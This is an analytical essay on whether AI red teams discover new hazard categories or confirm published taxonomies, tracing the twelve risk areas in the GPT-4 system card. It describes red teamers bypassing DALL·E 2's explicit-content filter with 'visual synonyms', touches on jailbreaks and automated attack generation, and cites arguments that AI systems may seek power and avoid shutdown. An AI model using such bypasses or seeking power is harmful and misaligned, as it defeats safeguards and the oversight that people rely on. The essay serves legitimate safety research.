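# Do red teamers originate hazard categories or confirm existing taxonomies?

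## What counts as a red team originating a hazard category

AI red teaming is a structured attempt by people or programs to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. A doctor might try to get a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, or a program might send it thousands of prompts while a second model marks the answers. AI companies borrowed the term from information security, where a red team plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, note that "boundary or stress testing" is a better term for getting a model to produce harmful outputs. The wording matters here because a tester can only test a boundary that someone has already defined.

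*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its major models since 2022. OpenAI publishes the results mainly in system cards, the documents developers release with a model to report its risks, tests and safeguards. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for example, covers OpenAI's work with outside experts, its evaluations of key risks and the steps it took to reduce them. Much of a card is organized by named kinds of harm, such as privacy or cybersecurity.

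Researchers also publish ordered lists of harms, called taxonomies, which they may derive from concepts or from evidence. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies to AI companies, partly because they can feed into other methods of assessing risk. Red teaming is an obvious example. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, propose standard descriptions of individual risks, each tied to existing taxonomies, and suggest that red teamers start from them for "guidance and inspiration".

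An OpenAI white paper (Ahmad and colleagues, 21 November 2024) lists four things that external red teaming achieves, with "Discovery of novel risks" first, ahead of stress-testing safeguards, adding expert knowledge and providing independent assessment. But in the GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, OpenAI says it chose its red teamers' areas of expertise based partly on "prior observed risks in language models and AI systems". Experts recruited to examine risks already observed will mostly find those risks.

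The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other. The GPT-4 card also mentions "nascent risks that are poorly understood", and the white paper acknowledges that OpenAI's own staff usually set the first priorities, which outsiders may then broaden. Red teamers can therefore discover new categories in a campaign that began from a list. It is unclear how often they do, and the answer affects how much a system card should reassure a reader. A long campaign offers some protection against unforeseen harms if red teams regularly find kinds of harm that nobody had listed, but little beyond the harms already listed if they mostly confirm the list. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) compile a taxonomy and warn that such classifications direct action to some issues over others.

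### Categories, findings and techniques

Derczynski and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a potential source of an adverse outcome, a harm is the outcome once it has happened, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For example, bleach is a hazard, and a chemical burn from spilled bleach is a harm.

A hazard category is a named kind of harm, such as "privacy", that a developer uses to organise testing, reporting or policy. A finding is a particular harmful output or behaviour that someone sees in testing, such as the model giving out a private person's home address. An attack technique is a way to get past a system's safeguards and produce a known kind of harm, for instance by putting the request for the address inside a short story.

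The three turn up at very different rates. A busy campaign can produce hundreds of findings and several new techniques without adding a category. Those findings and techniques are useful, and a developer can fairly call them discoveries. But they do not show that red teamers identified a kind of harm the developer had not considered, which is what "novel risks" suggests to most readers.

### The taxonomies in print before GPT-4

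Deciding whether a category was new requires knowing what had already been published. Two taxonomies are the main reference points for language models of the GPT-4 period.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out the older taxonomy in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which lists 21 risks in six areas. They worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and released it that December. They drew on research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and the social sciences, along with civil society reports, news stories and their own experience.

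| Area in the December 2021 report | Risks listed under it |
| --- | --- |
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some social groups |
| Information Hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation Harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, for example in medicine or law; nudging users towards unethical or illegal acts |
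| Malicious Uses | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and impersonation scams; code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Overreliance or unsafe use after treating the system as human-like; exploiting users' trust to obtain private information; stereotypes implied by the product's gender or ethnic identity |
| Automation, Access and Environmental Harms | Environmental costs of operation; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to benefits |

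The conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, June 2022), kept the 21 risks and six areas but renamed the first area "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". It also explained more fully how DeepMind researchers held workshops to imagine risks that had not yet appeared, then searched the literature for gaps. Both versions mark each risk as "observed", meaning that evidence of it in language models already existed, or "anticipated". So a hazard could be in print before any model had shown it, and a red team that later produced the first real instance would be confirming a prediction.

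*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from many published lists of AI risks, used the Weidinger taxonomy as its starting point because it was among the most cited and covered areas that recurred in other taxonomies.

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks from models that combine language with images or robotics, risks that depend on a specific application, and risks that need capabilities several years away. They referred readers to the AI safety literature for some of the longer-term ones, and expected to have missed other risks. A hazard's absence from their table is therefore weak evidence that it was new, especially for image generators or systems that act on their own.

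The other taxonomy has a wider scope. Shelby and colleagues, several of them at Google, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks about algorithmic systems of all kinds, including search engines and facial recognition as well as language models. Their preprint appeared in October 2022 and the conference paper in August 2023. They sorted harms under five themes:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasing social groups
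- allocative harms, meaning lost opportunities or money
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some people
- interpersonal harms, including privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and diminished health and well-being
- social system or societal harms, which take in information, cultural, political, economic and environmental harms

OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, after both Weidinger versions had appeared. The Shelby preprint came out two months after recruiting began, so OpenAI could not have used it to draw up its first list of areas. But Shelby et al. finished extracting harms from their sources in July 2022, so any harm they took from an earlier article was in print before the experts started.

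### Four questions and five outcomes

Tracing a category means putting four questions to the public record.

- **Print.** Had anyone published the hazard before the campaign began?
- **Brief.** Did the developer name it in the brief, the areas and instructions that red teamers receive before they start?
- **Credit.** Does the developer say that red teamers brought it up?
- **Uptake.** Did the hazard become a heading, an evaluation or a rule?

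Uptake depends on the developer. Ahmad and colleagues describe how, after a campaign at OpenAI, staff sort the examples by whether an existing policy covers them. Where none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or to change how the model should behave. A new category can emerge at that point, but only if the company adopts what a red teamer noticed. A count of originated categories will therefore miss real discoveries that the company declined to adopt.

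When a developer credits red teamers with discovering a hazard, it may overstate their role. OpenAI lists public trust among the benefits of red teaming, which gives it a reason to be generous with such credit. The credit is stronger evidence when the developer says what the testers saw and what changed afterwards.

The answers lead to one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the record shows |
| --- | --- |
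| Originated | The hazard is absent from earlier publications and from the brief; the developer credits red teamers and takes it up as a category of its own |
| Extended | Red teamers added a new kind of failure under an existing category, or brought in a published hazard that the brief had left out |
| Confirmed | The developer asked red teamers to test a known category, and they showed that the model exhibits it |
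| Other origin | The category entered through incidents, user reports, internal testing outside red teaming, research, law or company policy |
| Untraceable | The public record does not show where the category came from |

Both "confirmed" and "other origin" describe categories that began outside the red team, but they differ in the red team's role. A category is "confirmed" if the developer asked for it and the testers demonstrated it, even if the idea came from a research paper. "Other origin" applies if the category reached the system card by another route and there is no record of red teamers playing that role.

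If a developer publishes a hazard category without saying who raised it, that should not count as a "no" to whether a red team originated it. The outcome is usually "untraceable", because an outsider cannot tell from the heading alone whether it came from a lawyer's memo or a tester's report.

### Visual synonyms in DALL·E 2

The questions can be applied to one of OpenAI's own examples. Red teamers testing DALL·E 2 found that they could get around its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", which are harmless words for things that look like the content a filter is meant to stop. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system.

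This was a success for the testers, but Ahmad and colleagues classify it as stress-testing mitigations, which they keep separate from discovering novel risks. Applying the four questions supports that classification. The episode could be mistaken for the discovery of a new hazard, especially since they write that red teamers identified "a category of visual synonyms".

A hazard closely related to machine-made sexual imagery was described in print about three years before DALL·E 2. Koessler and Schuett cite a 2019 article for the danger that image generators could produce deepfake pornography without the subject's consent. For the term "visual synonyms", the white paper cites two papers from 2011 and 2012 on image retrieval, which means finding matching pictures in a collection. Those papers show that the term already existed, but not that anyone had used visual synonyms to get past a content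 filter.

It is harder to tell whether the brief covered explicit content, but it probably did, because OpenAI already knew of the harm and had built defences against it before the testers got past them. Credit for the finding clearly goes to the red teamers. It led to stronger safeguards but no new heading. A newsletter summary of the DALL·E 2 risks, year2049's *DALL·E 2*, places visual synonyms under "Explicit content". The *DALL·E 3 System Card* discusses the same trick, which also worked on early versions of that model, under "Racy Content".

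According to a second-hand summary by year2049, visual synonyms could suggest violence as well as nudity. That the method works for two different harms is a fair sign that it is an attack technique rather than a hazard category.

The category here is sexual content, and the outcome is "confirmed" because the testers showed that the model would still produce a harm OpenAI already meant to prevent. This assumes that OpenAI's brief included sexual content. If it didn't, the same evidence would make the outcome "extended", because the testers would have brought in a published hazard on their own initiative. The testers did not originate the category in either case.

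### Broad headings and the two counts

It is hard to tell whether a red team originated a hazard category, mainly because a broad enough existing heading will cover almost any finding after the fact. For example, "Malicious Uses" covers anything a bad actor might do with a language model, and "Social system harms" covers nearly everything else.

Whether a hazard counts as new can depend on how narrowly it is described. Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3 exposed gaps around pictures of self-harm, and that OpenAI later built automated evaluations for some of the areas where testers had found gaps. The hazard looks old under the Shelby taxonomy, which already included "diminished health and well-being" under "interpersonal harms". But if the hazard is described as "pictures of self-harm that an image generator makes on request", it matches no line in either taxonomy.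 Two people could therefore read the same documents correctly and disagree about whether the hazard is new.

Defining hazard categories more narrowly replaces one problem with another. If the descriptions are narrow enough, every finding becomes its own category, and red teams originate dozens in a week.

There is also no natural unit for deciding what counts as a new category. Shelby and colleagues say they merged "physical harm" and "physical injury" into one code and kept the number of major categories manageable for a practitioner who knows little about the subject. Privacy has two lines in the Weidinger table and one sub-theme in Shelby's. Derczynski and colleagues compared the two taxonomies and found both "too broad" for assessing individual risks, and they allow that a risk may fit several categories or none.

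A red team's finding should be compared with the individual risks in a taxonomy, not the broader areas above them. For example, "leaking private information" counts as an earlier publication of a privacy hazard, but "Information Hazards" alone does not. If a tester who had read only the old heading would not have known to look for the new failure, the heading probably seems to cover it only in hindsight. Both checks help, but they still require judgement, and people will disagree about particular cases.

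That is why there are two counts. The strict count includes only categories with the outcome "originated", and the lenient count adds those with the outcome "extended". Neither includes untraceable categories, though some of them may be real discoveries. The strict count is very sensitive to how broad the headings are, because one broad phrase in an old taxonomy is enough to change "originated" to "extended". That change doesn't affect the lenient count, but the lenient count does lose a case when a reader interprets an old heading so broadly that the red team seems only to have confirmed it.

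## How developers recruit red teamers and choose the areas to test

Red teamers can originate a hazard only if it wasn't already in their brief, and developers decide much of that brief before any outside tester sees the model. OpenAI has described in fair detail how it does this, beginning with GPT-4.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the same month GPT-4 finished training, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. The company therefore probably had little experience with the finished model when it decided whom to approach first. It eventually engaged more than 50 people, most of whom worked in fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), trust and safety, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education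 or healthcare.

OpenAI gives two of its reasons for choosing these fields. One was previously observed risks, for which the card cites DeepMind's December 2021 taxonomy and a July 2022 OpenAI hazard analysis of code-writing models. By OpenAI's own account, then, a published taxonomy influenced its choice of red teamers.

The other reason was growing user interest in applying language models to a particular domain. This leaves more room for unexpected findings, because if people start asking a chatbot for legal advice, a lawyer who tests it may discover failures that no list of risks mentions. But OpenAI had picked law as a subject before the lawyer began testing.

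Within each field, OpenAI looked for people with earlier research or experience in the risk area. It acknowledges that this favoured people with advanced degrees or industry backgrounds, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It adds that its way of finding researchers probably "privileges the kinds of risks that are top of mind" in academia and at AI firms. OpenAI gains nothing by admitting this, so the admission is fairly good evidence.

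Experts could still notice something unexpected, inside or outside their own field, but recruiting by field affected where the 50 of them were likely to look. For example, OpenAI doesn't list children's use of chatbots among the fields it recruited for, though an education or healthcare specialist might well have raised it.

The list was also only a starting point. OpenAI says it began with a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk, tested those areas and adjusted along the way. The experts' early findings prompted safety research and further rounds of testing. This process gave testers a chance to introduce new categories, but the description of the method doesn't identify any area that OpenAI added because of what a tester found.

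### OpenAI's campaign design

By November 2024 OpenAI had a general procedure, which Ahmad and colleagues describe in the company's white paper. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a post published the same day, gives a shorter version.

A campaign starts with threat modelling, a structured attempt to identify and rank possible risks. Staff can consider early evaluation results, areas where earlier models caused content-policy problems, the expected uses of the system and the wider context. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a letter to the US standards agency, gives an example of that context: 2024 was a major election year in many countries. Ideally, each area then gets questions or hypotheses about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

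Ahmad and colleagues include a table of example areas and questions. The medicine questions include whether the model has become more overconfident and whether it invents more citations. The only privacy question is whether the model can produce private information or help someone find it. In the table, they describe the questions as illustrative and invite red teamers to help shape them, but most of the questions concern a kind of failure that someone at OpenAI already had in mind.

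According to the white paper, OpenAI's own staff set the first priorities because they see the evaluation results first and know what the developers expect the model to be able to do. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities and power-seeking. For DALL·E 3, they were more concerned with misleading images and with bias in how the model depicted people.

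OpenAI says it then uses these priorities to form the team. In 2023, the company had put out a call for a standing pool of testers, the Red Teaming Network. The selection criteria listed in the letter begin with demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant domain. They also include geographic diversity, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. These criteria should widen the range of testers beyond the GPT-4 group, but OpenAI still recruits each candidate for a domain.

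The testers then receive instructions and access to some version of the model. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the instructions might include a description of the model and its safeguards, guidance on the interface, the risk areas that OpenAI has prioritised, and directions for writing up results. The write-up usually follows a set format, which commonly includes the prompt and the output, a risk level, and the category or domain of the finding.

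That last field could hide new hazards, because a tester who sees something odd has to name it, and the easiest name is probably one already in the instructions. If a voice model gives worse answers to people with a particular accent, one tester might label this "bias" and another "poor audio quality". Neither label would suggest a new hazard to the person who later sorts the reports. Testers can also add notes on context, which would help if somebody reads them with new categories in mind.

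According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff sort red teamers' findings by policy, drawing on the company's usage policies, the categories in its moderation tool and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The sorting therefore starts from what OpenAI already prohibits or wants its models to do.

### Where outsiders can widen the search

But according to the same documents, outsiders may broaden the areas of testing. Ahmad and colleagues add that when a campaign aims to understand new risks, testers often receive open-ended instructions and can explore the model as they choose. More structured campaigns may fix the domains and threat models in advance.

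Giving testers early versions without safeguards may also allow open-ended discovery of new risks, because they can see what the model can do before it is trained to refuse. But OpenAI found that domain experts had difficulty using the GPT-4 base model effectively, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

OpenAI has also repeatedly described open-ended testing as a goal. Its GPT-4 card urges developers to build evaluations that are "open-ended enough to detect unforeseen risks". The letter to NIST allows for new domains as models gain capabilities and people find new uses for them, and the *GPT-4o System Card* says OpenAI asked testers to assess novel potential risks.

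These passages show that OpenAI's process allows for discovery, but not how often anyone makes use of this, because nearly all of them describe what testers may do or what campaigns can include. The most concrete example in the 2024 post is a narrower campaign for the o1 models, which OpenAI designed around areas that were already recognised concerns: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), requests for help with planning real-world attacks, safe use in the natural sciences, and broader topics such as the models' ability to do AI research.

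Developers who recruit red teamers by domain give them part of a brief, even when the instructions are open. A virologist who has joined a campaign because OpenAI wanted biological expertise knows roughly what the company hopes to learn, even if the instructions say to try anything.

Automated red teaming doesn't obviously avoid this problem. OpenAI describes a method in which one model generates requests for illicit advice, such as how to steal a car, and another learns to get ChatGPT to answer them. The second model is rewarded for succeeding and for using attacks that differ from past attempts. This should produce a wide variety of attack techniques, but a person has supplied the kind of harm, illicit advice, before the search begins, and the reward for variety applies to the attacks.

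### Anthropic's experts and crowdworkers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chooses the topics in advance for much of its expert red teaming. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which outside specialists examine topics that the company's Usage Policy covers. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, works on child safety; the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections; and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. Each group brings knowledge that Anthropic lacks, but on a subject for which Anthropic has already written a rule.

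A separate programme covers threats to national security, concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and risks from AI systems that act autonomously. The experts first describe a possible threat clearly, then try to draw it out of the model. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* calls for a well-defined research plan and for experts to spend more than 100 hours, collectively, on a target domain. Spending that much time on a domain chosen beforehand could well reveal dangerous abilities that a quick test would miss.

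Anthropic has also used an open brief. In research that began in mid-2022, it asked crowdworkers to use their own judgement and risk tolerance to decide what to attack, instead of assigning them specific threats. Anthropic explains that it hadn't released Claude at the time and that the work was purely research. It also describes the 2023 public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference as open-ended. Thousands of people tested models from Anthropic and other companies there.

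So Anthropic gave its clearest open brief to crowdworkers testing an unreleased system, and gave its specialists defined subjects. This division is sensible because few crowdworkers could tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen were any good, and testing for offensive jokes would waste a virologist's expertise. But it means that the people with the most freedom to name a new hazard are often the least able to recognise a technical one.

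Anthropic says it does most of its red teaming in English, from the perspective of people based in the United States. In a project with two Singaporean organizations, however, testers worked in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on topics relevant to Singapore. People with local knowledge may notice harms that an American team would overlook, even if the project starts from a list of topics.

### Google DeepMind's generated instructions

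Google DeepMind researchers have argued for tighter instructions. In a paper that again has Laura Weidinger and John Mellor as its first two authors, as the 2021 taxonomy did, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a system that generates a separate assignment for each red-teaming attempt. It combines up to five elements:

- a rule from a confidential Google content safety policy, which the tester must try to make the model break
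- how hard to push, from low to high
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chooses freely
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

A tester might have to pose as someone looking for information and coax the model into a stereotype about women of a certain ethnicity. In January 2024, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations this way. Afterwards they recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule, so even the question about unexpected failures was based on the policy.

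The argument for this design is that open-ended tasks don't guarantee broad coverage. Weidinger and colleagues warn that people given such tasks may drift towards harms that are familiar or easy to provoke, so that hundreds of attempts cover the same area. Precise assignments are a good way to spread testers evenly over the area the developer wants to cover, but they only cover hazards that the developer already has a rule for.

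A comparison in the paper suggests that neither approach comes close to matching what users complain about. The researchers took conversations from STAR, Anthropic's crowdworker data, the DEF CON challenge and real use in which users had flagged undesired model behavior, and grouped them by subject. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's and about 0.5% of Anthropic's and DEF CON's.

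This shows that red teamers and ordinary users brought very different subjects to the models, whether or not the red teamers had an open brief. It does not prove that red teams missed a hazard, because users may flag a chatbot for being useless as well as for being harmful, and the clusters group conversations by subject rather than by kind of harm.

| Exercise | Who or what set the areas | Open brief? |
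| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 expert testing, OpenAI | Observed risks, user interest and other factors | No, since OpenAI recruited by field |
| o1 testing, OpenAI | The campaign's design | No |
| Exploratory campaigns, Ahmad and colleagues | Testers, often within a field they were hired for | Partly |
| Policy Vulnerability Testing, Anthropic | The company's Usage Policy | No |
| National security testing, Anthropic | A short list of threat domains | No |
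| Crowdworker research from 2022, Anthropic | The crowdworkers | Yes |
| STAR, Weidinger and colleagues | Rules in a content safety policy | No |

Developers published these accounts in the GPT-4 period and the year or so after it. The accounts are good evidence of how the categories in the early system cards originated, but weaker evidence of current practice, because developers now test models that can do far more on their own.

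### From company policy to taxonomy and back

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both take areas for testing directly from their own policies. Company policies also reach red teams indirectly, through research taxonomies that are based on them but look like independent lists of risks.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws a taxonomy of risks from 16 policies by nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These are mostly terms of service, acceptable use policies and similar documents, which restrict how customers may use a model. The taxonomy also incorporates government rules from the European Union, the United States and China. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), released a month later, is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built on those categories.

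Researchers also recommend that red teams start from such material. In their survey of the field, *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) call the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies "a good starting point" for defining harmful behaviour. They list sample taxonomies that can guide practitioners, including the categories in OpenAI's moderation tool, and cite earlier work on the need to define the risks clearly before red teaming begins.

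Suppose a company bans the use of its chatbot for unlicensed medical advice. Researchers collect the ban from the policy and add "unlicensed medical advice" to a taxonomy. A red team at another company takes the taxonomy as its brief, tries the prompts and gets the model to give such advice. The resulting system card has a heading that goes back to the first company's decision about what to forbid, though it appears to have independent support from industry policy, academic research and hands-on testing. That decision may have come from a lawyer or from an embarrassing news story.

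The main problem in this example is double counting. The testing and the hazard are both real, but agreement among a policy, a taxonomy and a red team is poor evidence that three groups arrived at the category separately, and no evidence that the red team originated it.

It is unclear how often the full circle occurs, because its individual links are well documented but in different cases. OpenAI cited a taxonomy when explaining its choice of experts for GPT-4, but DeepMind had built that taxonomy largely from research and workshops. Anthropic's policy testing and STAR both go directly from policy to brief, without a taxonomy. Verma and colleagues recommend using published categories in red teaming, but their recommendation doesn't show that a particular developer did so.

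New hazards can also enter the loop from outside. Governments write rules, and Verma and colleagues advise practitioners to add categories for their domain, such as avoiding investment advice in finance. If OpenAI writes a new policy because a red-team finding fits none of the old ones, the next researcher to compile a taxonomy from company policies will include it. Every later company that tests for that category would then seem to be confirming an existing one, and their documents might not mention that it started with a red team.

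### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

System cards describe testing that has already happened. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A score of 10% means that the company barely acknowledges the subject.

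Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on having a process to identify unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, indicate that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no framework in which a company explicitly aims to discover new categories.

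The companies scored considerably higher on the criterion for covering known risk domains, with OpenAI at 63% and Google DeepMind at 43%. Most of the frameworks track two to four domains, typically some combination of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

Every company also scored 10% or below on feeding red-team findings into its risk models, which describe how a hazard could lead to harm. This may be the more important result, because a new hazard that a red teamer notices won't become a category unless the company has some way to act on it, and the frameworks contain almost no written commitment to do so.

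OpenAI's commitments to look for new kinds of risk were once stronger. Stelling and colleagues note that an early version of its framework included a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and described the existing ones as "almost certainly not exhaustive". In February 2024, OpenAI still told NIST that the framework committed it to watch for "unknown unknown" risks. SaferAI gave the later version it assessed at most 10% for this.

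These scores cover written commitments in one type of document, so they are weak evidence of what companies actually do. Stelling and colleagues chose to leave out system cards and research papers, which SaferAI had included in its first assessment in 2024. They give the example of Anthropic's open-ended research from 2022. If the current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether it continues or was a one-off experiment. A company could run an open-ended campaign before every release and still score 0%. OpenAI asked GPT-4o testers to look for novel risks, but this did not count toward its score.

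The opposite error is also possible, since a company can promise a process and then neglect it or carry it out badly. Because the frameworks focus on catastrophe, they are a poor place to look for new categories in areas such as privacy or bias. And SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Still, written commitments matter more now that some have legal force. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as similar to some of the Code's provisions but leave a detailed comparison to future work. A score of 0% for unknown risks therefore doesn't show that a company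 falls short of the Code.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. It is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. But promising to search for unlisted hazards would add a commitment that a company could violate, which gives it a reason to leave any open-ended red teaming it does out of its framework.

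## Origins of the twelve risk areas in the GPT-4 system card

The GPT-4 system card is useful for tracing where hazard categories come from, because OpenAI lists the risks it explored, gives each its own section and usually cites earlier work. Five of the twelve areas concern what the model writes or reveals: hallucinations (invented facts), disinformation, privacy, harmful content, and harms of representation, allocation and quality of service (such as stereotyping). Two more, weapons proliferation and cybersecurity, concern how the model could help attackers. The other five are users' overreliance on the model, economic impacts, the acceleration of AI development, interactions with other systems, and risky emergent behaviours such as power-seeking.

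All twelve are headings, so the question about uptake answers itself. The questions about print, brief and credit are harder.

OpenAI's general descriptions give little evidence of whether the twelve areas came from testing. The card lists them under the title "GPT-4 Observed Safety Challenges", which suggests that testing revealed them. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reprints the card, introduces them as "some of the risks we foresee". OpenAI published both phrases after about seven months of testing, so the risks it foresaw may include ones its testers had already found.

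### The literature behind the headings

The card's 105 numbered references show what OpenAI knew to be in print by March 2023. Only works from before August 2022, when the company began recruiting experts, can show that a hazard predates the red-teaming campaign. The dates below come mostly from the card's reference list, which sometimes gives the date of a revised version. For example, it dates a well-known 2017 paper on learning from human preferences to February 2023. Such errors can make a hazard look newer than it is, but not older. A bigger weakness of this evidence is that a paper can discuss a subject without describing the exact failure that GPT-4's testers later saw.

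Eight of the twelve risk areas clearly match risks on a list of 21 that Weidinger and colleagues published in December 2021, eight months before OpenAI began recruiting red teamers. Hallucinations correspond to false or misleading information, harmful content to toxic language, and economic impacts to inequality and lower job quality. Bias, disinformation, privacy, cyberattacks and overreliance each match at least one risk on the list.

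Most of these hazards are older than DeepMind's list. OpenAI's references on bias go back to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who examined gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Its references on automation and jobs go back to DeCanio's *Robots and humans* (2016). For disinformation, OpenAI cites its own November 2019 announcement of the full-sized GPT-2 model. For hallucinations, it cites Maynez and colleagues (2020), who studied factual errors in machine-written summaries. Elsewhere in the card, it uses *RealToxicityPrompts* by Gehman and colleagues (2020), a set of 100,000 sentence fragments for testing whether a model continues them with abuse. Its main source on privacy is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* by Carlini and colleagues (2021). Passi and Vorvoreanu had published a review of research on overreliance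 by June 2022.

Risky emergent behaviours, acceleration and interactions with other systems have no line in the DeepMind list, partly because its compilers left out distant risks and those that depend on a particular application. OpenAI's references supply older sources for them:

- For power-seeking, the main concern under risky emergent behaviours, OpenAI cites Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, among others. The argument is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down.
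- Acceleration means that releasing a model could push rival developers to race and neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had modelled such a race in *Racing to the precipice*, and OpenAI had put the same worry into its Charter in 2018.
- On interactions between systems, the earliest reference that clearly describes a hazard is Calvano and colleagues (2019), on pricing programs that collude with one another.

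The card cites only official definitions on weapons proliferation, from the US Department of Commerce and NATO, and its cybersecurity section has no references. Koessler and Schuett cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) for both cyberattacks and terrorists who use AI to obtain toxins, pathogens or weapons. The DeepMind list only partly matches the card's weapons heading, because its entry covers computer code for weapons and not advice on building one.

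### Outcomes for the twelve areas

OpenAI doesn't say which experts tested which area, so the third column below pairs its recruiting fields with the headings by subject.

| Area | Earliest clear publication | Did OpenAI recruit for it? | What OpenAI credits to red teamers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | Not as a separate field | Nothing in this section | Other origin |
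| Harmful content | Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | Yes: trust and safety | Five kinds of content, from "intentional probing" | Confirmed |
| Representation, allocation and quality of service | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016 | Yes: fairness | Further evidence of social bias | Confirmed |
| Disinformation and influence operations | OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Yes: disinformation and misinformation | Convincing propaganda and plausible campaign plans | Confirmed |
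| Weapons proliferation | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Yes: chemistry, biological and nuclear risk | Faster research, and feedback on a user's own plans | Confirmed |
| Privacy | Carlini and colleagues, 2021 | No field listed | Unclear | Other origin |
| Cybersecurity | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Yes: cybersecurity | Explanations of some software flaws, and realistic phishing emails | Confirmed |
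| Risky emergent behaviours | Omohundro, 2008 | Yes: alignment research | A mostly negative result | Other origin |
| Interactions with other systems | Calvano and colleagues, 2019, for part of the heading | No field listed | A chain of tools that found chemicals for sale | Extended |
| Economic impacts | DeCanio, 2016 | Yes: economics | Nothing | Other origin |
| Acceleration | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 | Forecasters, for a separate exercise | Nothing | Other origin |
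| Overreliance | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Yes: human-computer interaction | Nothing | Other origin |

In the five "confirmed" areas, OpenAI had already identified the risk before the red teamers arrived, and they mostly measured what the model could do. On weapons, they put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. OpenAI needed these findings before the launch, and only specialists could have made the judgments behind them.

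Harmful content is the least certain classification of the five, because OpenAI doesn't say who did the "intentional probing". If only its own staff did it, as part of routine testing, its row would change to "other origin".

The red teamers also covered only part of the heading on representation, allocation and quality of service. OpenAI says its testing concentrated on representation. It found, for example, that some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. For quality of service, the card cites differences in GPT-4's performance between languages. OpenAI measured these with a benchmark, translating a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects and comparing the model's accuracy in each language.

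Acceleration is the easiest risk area to classify because OpenAI had been worried about it for years and did not study it by trying to make GPT-4 misbehave. Instead, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect a race between developers. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and announcing it more quietly would each reduce acceleration.

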